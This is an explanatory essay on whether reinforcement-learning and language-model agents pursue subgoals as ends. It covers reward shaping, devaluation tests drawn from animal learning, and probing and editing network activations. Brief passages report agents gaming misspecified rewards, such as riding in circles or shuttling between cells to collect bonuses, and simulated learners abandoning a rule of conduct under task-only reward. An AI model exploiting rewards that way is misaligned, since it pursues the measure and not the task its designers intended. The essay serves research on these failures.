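Even an agent that passed all these tests might be responding to a reward for the subgoal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a task with three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the final state gives a large reward, $M$. After reaching the final state, the agent returns to the ordinary one and usually has to wait there a long time. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the intermediate state's reward to $M/20$, perhaps to speed up learning.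 If the wait is long enough, the agent maximises the mistaken reward by staying in the intermediate state for ever.

With $M = 20$, the agent collects 1 per step under the designer's reward and −1 under the true one. The designer's reward had already made a means into an end, so the agent would only appear to have done so itself. A grid agent trained with a bonus for reaching the east doorway could keep heading there for the same reason.

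## Removing the reward that taught the subgoal

A designer can teach an agent the way to the east doorway by giving it a bonus for getting there. This is a shaping reward, an extra reward added during training to lead the agent towards a subgoal. The bonus gives the agent good reason to take the eastern route even when the southern one is shorter, so an obvious test of whether it wants the doorway for its own sake is to remove the bonus and see whether it still goes there. Persistence wouldn't settle the question, because agents can keep seeking a subgoal for other reasons. Researchers who study animal learning usually treat this kind of persistence as a sign of habit.

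### Two removals that prove nothing

The test is useless if the researcher freezes the agent's weights before withdrawing the bonus, because reward changes an ordinary agent's behavior only through learning. The agent's policy chooses actions based on the state of the environment, so with learning switched off it would choose the same actions even if the bonus became a penalty. The exceptions are agents that receive the reward as part of their input, and agents that plan from a stored record of each outcome's value, if the researcher changes that record.

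Even if the agent goes on learning, some bonuses make no difference to which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. The designer gives every state a number, $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem states that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this if the designer has no further information about how the environment works and gives rewards.

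The reason is that the potentials cancel. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, add up the discounted bonuses for a run of $n$ moves:

$$\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each move adds a term that the next move subtracts. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, the terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every route from $s_0$.

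Suppose the east doorway has a potential of 0.5 and every other cell has 0. The doorway is four moves from the cell where the grid agent slipped. The fourth move adds $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the fifth, which takes the agent out of the doorway, subtracts 0.5. After discounting, these cancel ($0.9^3 \times 0.45 \approx 0.33$ and $0.9^4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$), so the eastern route is still worth 0.21 and the southern one 0.25. A plain bonus of 0.5 for the first arrival has no later subtraction to cancel it, so it raises the eastern route to $0.21 + 0.9^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$ and makes going east the best policy for as long as the bonus lasts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which path the agent prefers.

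Repeatable bonuses are worse. Ng and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a destination but learned to ride in circles, collecting a bonus for progress on each lap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a similar bonus in two small grid worlds, where they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the exit without penalizing it for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned the task. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells yielded a reward of about 2, while the task itself never yielded more than 1.

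The theorem covers only optimal policies, which a real agent may never learn. In a grid with a line of lava and one gap, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a potential based on straight-line distance to the exit. It was negative everywhere except at the end of a run, where it was 0. Stepping into the lava ended the run, so halfway along the route it earned about 0.5 at once, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the exit. The totals for whole runs cancelled, as the theorem requires, but agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. With another potential, based on the shortest path, some agents in a lava-free grid got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

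Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent given potential-based shaping makes the same learning updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with its value estimates raised by the potentials. So if an agent persists with a bad detour after potential-based shaping, the shaping didn't make the detour the best choice, and unfinished learning is a more likely cause.

A brief change in behaviour after the removal would be just as uninformative. In the example, the agent's learned value for the doorway cell still includes the old 0.5 penalty for leaving it. Once the bonus and the penalty are gone, that value is 0.5 too low, and moving into the doorway looks 0.45 worse than it is until the agent relearns the value. The agent may avoid the doorway for a while, although the best policy hasn't changed.

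### How long slow learning lasts

The remaining case is a bonus that changed the best policy and is withdrawn while the agent is still learning. Even then, the agent won't stop pursuing the subgoal at once, and we can calculate the delay with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that a detour through the doorway is worth 0.8 in task reward and carried a bonus of 0.5, so the agent has learned to value it at 1.3. The alternative is worth 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, each detour without the bonus closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and 0.8. After $n$ detours, the estimate is

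$$0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9^n.$$

The value is 0.903 after the fifteenth update and first falls below 0.9 after the sixteenth, when it is 0.893. So an agent with no attachment to the doorway still makes sixteen unrewarded detours before it switches.

More generally, if the bonus was $b$, the alternative is better by $g$ and the learning rate is $\alpha$, the agent switches after the first whole number of updates greater than

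$$\frac{\ln(g/b)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the bonus had been ten times as large, the agent would make 38 detours instead of 16. With the original bonus and a learning rate of 0.01, it would make 161, so the number of detours means little unless the researcher knows the agent's learning rate.

The delay is longer if the agent makes its choice some way from the doorway. In the simplest form of Q-learning, each update uses the estimate for the next state, so the bad news travels back one move per run. If the bonus came on the fourth move after the choice, and we ignore discounting, the share of it still in the estimate after $n$ runs is

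$$\sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.1^j\, 0.9^{\,n-j}.$$

This has to fall below one fifth before the agent switches, which happens on the 54th run instead of the sixteenth.

Persistence can even be permanent. If the agent has hardly ever tried the alternative and values it at 0.7, its estimate for the detour will settle at 0.8 and remain higher. The agent would have to explore to find out that it was wrong.

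A fair test would therefore go as follows.

1. Check that the bonus was not potential-based and that it made the detour the best choice.
2. Make the agent take the alternative from the test cells until it values it correctly.
3. Delete any stored experience that includes the bonus, or correct the rewards in it.
4. Copy the agent. Train one copy with the bonus and one without it, and count how many detours the second copy makes before it stops.
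5. Repeat the whole procedure with an equal bonus for an equally costly detour to an empty corner.

The corner gives a measured baseline that doesn't depend on the formula. If the agent stops going to the corner after 20 trips but is still going to the doorway after 500, slow learning doesn't explain the continued trips.

### Agents that lost their reward

Prasad (2026) ran a direct version of this experiment in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Prasad trained agents in small grid worlds with one distorting change at a time, and named the resulting behaviour after psychiatric disorders. One agent earned a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, and the bonus halved with each visit. Another earned a bonus for standing on a "drug" tile in the corner opposite the exit. Others learned to avoid something, either from a penalty when a threat was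 in view or from a shock on a tile along the short route.

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, either keeping or removing the extra reward or penalty. Each average below is from five training runs and is given with its 95% confidence interval.

| What Prasad removed | Behaviour measured | If kept | If removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint bonus | Rate of checking | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
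| Drug-tile bonus | Occupancy of the tile | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Penalty for a threat in view | Choosing the valuable but risky exit | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.39 |
| Shock on the short route | Using the short route | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.39 |

The agents completely stopped seeking the checkpoint, which is the closest thing here to a subgoal. They also stopped seeking the drug tile, although some had previously given up the exit for it. The avoidance mostly persisted. Five runs would give the figure of 0.20 ± 0.39 if one agent recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all.

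The difference arises because an agent that overvalues a place keeps going there and corrects its estimate when it finds that the reward is gone, while an agent that undervalues a place stays away and never discovers its mistake. Prasad gives the same explanation for the avoidance and tested it by penalizing the safe route, with the penalty fading to zero during training. Afterwards, the agents chose the feared route 93% of the time in the threat task and 90% in the shock task. An earlier attempt to reward them for taking the feared route had failed because they never took it and so never received the reward.

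The behaviour that persisted after its cause was gone was the one that kept the agent away from new evidence. If the agents had come to value safety for itself, we might expect them to have gone back to the safe route once the penalty had faded, though the retraining could also have removed that preference.

Stored experience can also produce persistence. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first picked up a rule of conduct from humans, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. A network that kept retraining on all its old experience broke the rule with a probability of at most 0.0001, both before and after the sandbox. A network without this replay broke it every time by the end, in every run. The first network seemed to hold to the rule much more firmly, but it was still learning from examples in which following the rule was the right thing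 to do.

The order of training also mattered. When a shorter period in the sandbox came first, learners with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after ten times as much training with humans. Old experience continued to affect their behaviour whether it favoured good conduct or bad, as one would expect of an agent that averages over everything it has stored.

Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring their first object after retraining on another. Much like Prasad's avoiders, they didn't normally encounter the old object again once its reward was gone.

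### Persistence as a sign of habit

Suppose an agent passes the fair test and keeps making the detour long after the baseline has stopped. Researchers who study animal learning would hesitate to call this a goal, because persistence counts as evidence against a goal in their standard test.

The test is outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic procedure, which Adams and Dickinson developed. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating. When the rats return to the lever, they can press it freely but get no food, so they can't learn anything new about what pressing does.

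After moderate training, rats that no longer want the food press the lever less than rats that still do. This requires knowing that the lever produces the pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having, so experimenters conclude that the pressing was directed at a goal. After extensive training, the rats keep pressing for food they don't want. The experimenters call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing whatever the food is worth.

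One rat can show both patterns at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists*, rats kept pressing the lever after the experimenters had made the food unappealing, but they went less often to the tray where it arrived, so they evidently no longer wanted it. When pressing delivered the food again, rats that had received salt water instead of a drug pressed less. A habit can therefore persist despite what an animal knows about an outcome and still change once the response itself has bad results.

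Withdrawing a bonus is only partly like the rat experiment. An agent that keeps walking to the doorway and getting nothing learns directly that the walk brings no reward, whereas the rats were away from the lever when they learned about the food. A closer copy of the experiment would put the agent down beside the doorway, let it learn there that arriving brings no reward, and then test it from the far side of the room with learning switched off. An agent with a fixed table of moves would still head for the doorway, while one that plans its route from up-to-date values would not.

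Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an agent that looks a few steps ahead using what it has learned about the effects of its actions, and relies on a stored estimate for everything after that. They trained it for between 1 and 40 sessions, stopped all learning, and compared its behaviour with the food worth 1 and with the food worth −1. After 25 sessions, it immediately pressed less when the food was worth −1, although it could learn nothing during the test. This effect shrank with further training, so the agent moved from goal-like to habit-like behaviour without any change in its settings. The shift happened because the agent learns quickly what each action leads to but needs many sessions to learn long-run values, so the stored estimate gradually gains influence.

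### The dispute over training people into habits

The effect of long training is much less certain in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks and then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 students practiced pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks, for either 6 or 99 trials, before the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist. In two others, they used Tricomi's task.

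Two more groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, tried to repeat Tricomi's result and also found no effect of longer training. But in both studies, most people hadn't cut back on the spoiled snack after either amount of training. Both groups suggested that a single day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, so they may have been collecting it for later, or trying to do well in the experiment. The researchers therefore replaced the food with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they announced that either the gold or the diamonds would now reduce the player's earnings. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for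 two blocks in one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days.

The amount of training again made no difference, and this time most people stopped working for the bad outcome. Those who carried on tended to be people for whom the devaluation had failed, sometimes because they had misunderstood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera.

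Another way to look for habits is to reverse what a response does, so that pressing now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this in three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, and three days of training did not make people less sensitive to the change. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, though people reported that their responses felt more automatic. It adds that the effect of long training doesn't always appear in animals either.

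People may be good at overriding their habits when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work in which the same people responded habitually when forced to answer fast and followed their goals when they had longer. This result depends on the test, though, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two standard methods gave different results.

An artificial agent's persistence after devaluation can mean that the devaluation didn't work. A researcher who withdraws the doorway bonus should check that nothing else still rewards the agent for going there, such as a second shaping term or a worker's reward for getting close to its assigned subgoal. Checking the agent's own value estimate for the doorway is the equivalent of asking people how much they still like the snack.

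### When a means becomes an end

In the snack experiments, the persistence that looked like habit may have come from a goal that the researchers had failed to remove. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adults' motives often outlive the needs that produced them. He considered this normal and called it functional autonomy. One of his examples is a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living, comes to love sailing for its own sake, and still longs for the sea after he becomes a rich banker.

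According to Allport, someone who keeps seeking a thing after the original reward has gone may want it for its own sake. In outcome devaluation experiments, the same persistence is usually interpreted as habit. Allport allowed for both possibilities in later work, where he distinguished self-sustaining routines and addictions from interests and values that have become part of who a person is.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with an example. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant has to work out whether she likes vegetables or is eating them for her health. If she stopped choosing them after learning that they did nothing for her health, she had been choosing them as a means to health. If she kept choosing them, she might enjoy them or just be used to buying them.

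Reinforcement learning offers a partial mechanism for functional autonomy. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, explain that an agent that repeatedly succeeds through a subgoal can store the value of setting that subgoal, and so come to prefer it. The agent no longer has to work out each time why the doorway is useful.

But this stored value is a prediction of later reward, so continued learning will lower it on the schedule worked out above. The sailor's longing for the sea doesn't fade after sixteen voyages without pay. For an agent to match that, something inside it would have to keep rewarding it for reaching the doorway after the designer had stopped. An internal reward could do this if task reward never corrected it. In a manager-and-worker system, the manager might keep assigning the doorway and the worker would keep earning reward for reaching it,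 but a manager that still learned from task reward would eventually assign a different subgoal.

Freezing the agent before release also makes the stored value permanent, since nothing will correct it. But freezing preserves the agent's habits too, so other evidence is needed to tell whether it has kept an end it values or only a set of habitual moves.

### Telling a habit from an adopted end

One sign that an agent has adopted an end is that it finds new means to it, which the tests with blocked routes were designed to show. How much the agent will give up for the end is also evidence. Suppose the detour is worth 0.8, the alternative is worth 0.9, and the agent has come to value the doorway itself at 0.3. The detour is then worth 1.1 to the agent, so it should accept a toll of up to 0.2 to go that way and refuse a higher one. The limit should be the same if the agent loses value in another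 way, such as through a longer walk.

A habit has no such limit. If the agent learned about the toll somewhere else, it would still start on its usual moves however high the toll was, just as the overtrained rats pressed for food that made them ill. Repeated tolls would then weaken the habit, so the researcher has to look at the first few trips, before direct experience changes the behaviour.

An agent should also drop an adopted end once it has achieved it or found it impossible, the only two cases in which Cohen and Levesque's definition allows this. An agent that wants to reach the doorway should stop trying if it can see that someone has bricked it up, whereas an agent acting from habit would still walk to the wall. Achievement is harder to test, because the researcher has to say in advance what would count. For example, the agent shouldn't go back after a visit if its end is to have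 visited the doorway once, but it should stay there if its end is to be at the doorway.

These observations don't show whether an agent that can plan has adopted the subgoal as an end or is relying on an outdated estimate of its reward. Such an agent may go around an obstacle and accept a reasonable penalty because it still expects the old bonus. More training without the bonus distinguishes the two cases, provided the agent explores and has no old rewards in its memory.

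| Test after the bonus has gone | Outdated estimate, with planning | Habit | Adopted end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Goes round | Repeats the old moves | Goes round |
| Add a toll that it learned about elsewhere | Pays up to a limit, which falls with practice | Ignores the toll at first | Pays up to a steady limit |
| Brick up the doorway in full view | Stops | Sets off anyway | Stops |
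| Keep training without the bonus | Stops on the calculated schedule | Fades as the moves stop paying | Continues |

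## Looking for a represented subgoal inside the network

An agent can keep walking to the same doorway because of an outdated estimate, a habit or an adopted end, and it takes several behavioural tests to tell these apart. Researchers can also look inside the agent. If a goal is an internal state that controls behaviour, as on Abel and Ho's account, an agent with a goal should contain such a state. In a call-and-return agent, that state seems easy to find, because the program contains a variable that names the current subgoal.

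### The label that call-and-return has to store

A process is Markov if the probabilities of its future states depend only on its current state. Under call-and-return, the grid agent's walk from cell to cell is not Markov, because its next move depends on which option is running as well as on its current cell.

Per-step reselection avoids this problem. As Bacon and Precup (2016), in *A Matrix Splitting Perspective on Planning with Options*, explain, the options' policies then average into a single policy that depends only on the state:

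$$\sigma(a \mid s) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\,\pi_o(a \mid s).$$

An agent with no options that followed $\sigma$ would behave in the same way. Under call-and-return, there may be no policy that lets an agent without options do this. If the agent visits each cell equally often with the east and south options running, a policy that averages the two behaves like the coin-tossing controller in the transfer tests, which reached the east doorway first in 43% of runs. The call-and-return agent always reaches the east doorway first when the east option is running, and never does when the south option is running.

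Bacon and Precup restore the Markov property by adding the running option to the state. Any program that uses call-and-return therefore has to store a label for that option.

A researcher can read this label with perfect accuracy, and overwriting "east" with "south" would redirect the agent. Researchers normally hope to show that an internal representation can be read and that it controls behaviour, and this label meets both conditions. But it is no better evidence of a goal than the rule that requires it. The label would be there whatever the agent had learned, so its presence is certain on both the strategy reading and the goal reading. The label also contains no information about the doorway. It only identifies a policy and a termination function, so if a programmer swapped the contents of the two options, the label "east" would send the agent south.

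The label can also turn up where a researcher doesn't expect it. If one network carries out all the options, it needs the label as an input, so someone who searched the network's activity for the current subgoal would find it easily. But they would only have rediscovered a variable that the program gave the network.

Better evidence would be an internal state that represents the subgoal itself, such as where the doorway is in this particular building. The network would need to have learned this information and use it to choose actions. It should also be able to combine what it learned with new information, such as that a route is blocked.

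### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually check whether they can read the information from the network, and then change it to see whether the behaviour changes too.

1. Freeze the network, run it through many levels, and record its activations, the numbers its units produce at each step.
2. Label each recording with the fact of interest, such as the direction of the doorway the agent later reached.
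3. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations.
4. Test the probe on new levels, and compare it with one that sees only the network's input.
5. Edit the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, leave the input alone, and watch what the agent does.
6. Repeat the edit with random changes of the same size.

A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The simplest edit adds those weights to the activations:

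$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The fourth step is necessary because a probe may compute the answer itself. If the doorway is visible in the input, a good enough classifier could find it without relying on the network's computation.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that a probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the system. The fifth step is necessary because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the system uses it. To show that a board-game network uses its internal representation of the board, researchers have to change that representation without changing the record of moves. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, it is using the representation.

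A network can represent information without using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate small mazes, seeing only the cells next to them and remembering the ones they had already seen. A linear probe estimated how good each move was. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The models often moved back and forth between the same two cells, and 81% of the weakest model's runs contained such a loop. This looks like stubbornness from outside, but the language models, unlike the grid agent, had no execution rule that stopped them from comparing their options.

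Editing the activations along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction they derived from how the activations changed when they marked a cell as blocked or free. Applying these edits throughout a run raised the weakest model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 test mazes, and the other two models' rates by 6 and 9 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from a separate rule that replaced moves into known obstacles. The best direction for reading a value from the activations may therefore be a poor one for changing behaviour.

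### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

The best evidence of represented ends comes from agents with no imposed hierarchy. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone. It has no options, manager or termination function, and it chooses a new action at every move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it could stick to a plan, but nothing forces it to.

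Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". These probes did far better than ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

These routes behaved like plans. The network sometimes started with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. The agent also adapted its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which had never happened in training.

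To test whether the network used the routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long way. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
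|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Many of the random edits sent the agent the long way, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the network from it. This makes the 56% figure less impressive than it would seem without the comparison.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of network on hard, ordinary levels instead of specially built ones. Their results more sharply separate what a probe can read from the network from what the network uses. The first column of figures gives the probe's F1 score, which is 100 if it finds every true case and raises no false alarms. The other columns show how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The best case counts an edit as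 successful if any of the alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

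The last two rows are the closest this network has to a "current subgoal", and changing them hardly affected what the agent did. Someone who had stopped after probing would have reported a subgoal that the network apparently uses little.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also lock the agent into either of two equally good plans. But when they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent should abandon a plan for a better one if the plan is only a means to an end. They caution that they edited only the square where the box or agent was at the time, so traces of the original plan may have survived elsewhere and helped the agent recover.

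The network's memory consists of channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the squares of the board. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), made the probes unnecessary by finding that individual channels stand for directions of movement. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. Editing these channels redirected boxes 86.3% of the time and the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes, which had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In another test, the researchers wiped the 59 route-holding channels at every step, so that those channels could not carry information forward. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels.

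The most effective edits, at about 99%, were to channels that hold only the next move. These channels control behaviour almost completely but contain nothing about where the agent is going, so, as with the option label, control over behaviour is not enough to make a state a represented goal.

The route channels do have content about ends, because of how the network fills them. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, and another route can take its place. The researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes, which allowed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They conclude that the network pursues a learned objective through internal planning, and that this objective differs harmlessly from the training reward. That reward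 fell by 0.1 with every step, but the channels don't record a route's length, and the network favours shorter routes only because they tend to join up first.

That is a strong case that the network uses represented ends to choose its actions. It doesn't show that the network values those ends for themselves, because putting a box on a target earned reward in training and was necessary for finishing the level. Examining the network's internals can rule out that it is following a stored list of moves, but testing whether a subgoal is a means or an end still requires changing what the subgoal is useful for.

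A simpler network gives a similar result for a single destination. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that tracked the position of a piece of cheese. Editing these channels could send the agent towards a chosen square. Editing one channel gave a score of 0.647 for how likely the agent was to follow the path there, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

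### A key that opens nothing

Language model agents also have no built-in options that hold them to a subgoal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model well behind the best current ones. At each step, the model received a text map of the whole grid, reasoned in words and chose one move.

The researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each cell from the model's activations. A small neural network classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, with several cells around the true position marked as the goal, but the best guess was less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids.

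After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. The probes found only faint signs of longer plans. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

On average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that the model was often pursuing the goal with a poor picture of the grid. But the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some bad moves will look good on any blurred map.

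They had less success changing the model's behaviour by copying in activations from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer at once always did, at either the grid text or the last position before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like giving it a different grid, so this doesn't locate a representation of the goal.

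The same study included the useless key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit every time. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to the exit were equally short, and one of them went through a square with a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would pick it up in half. The model reached the exit slightly less often than on matching grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but the difference could be due to chance.

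The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. But the model may instead have drifted towards keys because it gave too much weight to the instructions about them. The prompt explained what keys do and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door, and it stayed the same when there was no door.

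Either way, a place can attract an agent without being one of its goals. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that made detours to places whose learned representation resembled that of its goal, even when a shorter path was open. Nobody had programmed it to seek such places, and the resemblance was enough to explain the detours.

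Two changes to the text would help separate the possible causes of the model's pull toward the key. If the pull disappeared when a meaningless symbol replaced the letter K, with the explanation of its use left in place, the likely cause would be an association with keys. If it disappeared when the researchers deleted the explanation, the likely cause would be that part of the prompt. If the pull survived both changes and the model went around obstacles to reach the object, that would look more like a goal. The probes can't distinguish these possibilities because they sorted cells only into agent, goal, wall and open space, with no category for keys.

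In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then studied the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Changing its behaviour through its activations was again difficult. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing one layer's activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases.

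Editing the model's written reasoning was far more effective. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure. Much of what steers an agent like this may be in the text it has just written.

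### Setting the label against the representation

A hierarchical agent can have both a stored label and a learned representation of where it is heading. Normally they agree, so an experimenter has to make them disagree to find out which one controls behaviour. Suppose an agent is walking east, and one network carries out both its east and south options. The network trained on rooms whose doorways moved about, so the label alone isn't enough to locate the doorway.

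1. Use probes and trial edits to find activations that represent the destination.
2. Leave the label at "east", and edit the representation so that it points to the south doorway. Repeat the edit at every step, in case the network recalculates.
3. Start again. Change the label to "south", and hold the representation at the east doorway.
4. As controls, make random edits of the same size, and copy activations between two runs with the same destination, which should change nothing.
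5. Repeat the whole procedure with the agent walking south at the beginning.

The third step has to hold the representation fixed. Otherwise the network could compute a new destination from the new label, and the agent would go south whether the representation or the label controlled its behavior.

| Representation changed to south, label left at east | Label changed to south, representation held at east | Likely explanation |
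|---|---|---|
| Goes south | Goes east | The label works by setting a represented destination |
| Goes east | Goes south | The label selects a stored routine, or the edit missed the representation that matters |
| Goes south | Goes south | Either can redirect the agent, unless it simply favours the south |
| Goes east | Goes east | Something that neither edit changed is in control, such as a second copy of the destination |

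The result in the first row would be good evidence that the agent steers by a represented end. Blocking the usual route to the edited destination would then show whether the representation specifies a place or a series of moves. The same procedure works if the agent learned the label, as with the codes in Kobayashi and colleagues' controller.

Even so, the label would set the destination, and the execution rule would hold the label in place. To learn whether the agent keeps the doorway as its destination by itself, the researcher has to move the exit while the agent reselects its subgoal at every step. If the represented destination moves with the exit, the doorway was a means of getting there. If it stays at the doorway and continues to guide the agent's movement after the agent has learned where the exit is, that strengthens the case that the agent has the doorway as a goal.

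### False positives and failed edits

As described earlier, researchers can find a subgoal that isn't there because a probe solves the task itself or reads the label, or because an edit works only by disrupting the network. They can also be misled if the doorway never moves, since a probe for "heading for the east doorway" may then be detecting only "about to go right". Editing what the probe detects would turn the agent without changing any represented destination. Researchers can check for this by testing the agent from several cells where reaching the same doorway requires different first moves. Strong edits need particular care, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that such edits could make the Sokoban agent act at random.

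Failed edits are harder to interpret because the researcher may have changed the wrong layer, or only one of several copies. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may capture only part of a representation spread across the network, so a weak effect could reflect a poor edit. It replies that its models also failed to act on beliefs they had stated, a result that involves no internal direction. This supports a gap between information and action in those models, but it doesn't help interpret a failed edit in an agent that can't report anything. Okcu and colleagues state that their results don't show that the information is unused.

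How much a failure should count depends on how often the edit would have worked. Suppose that a researcher thinks it equally likely that an agent does or doesn't steer by a represented doorway. If the edit would succeed in only a fifth of agents that do, a failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

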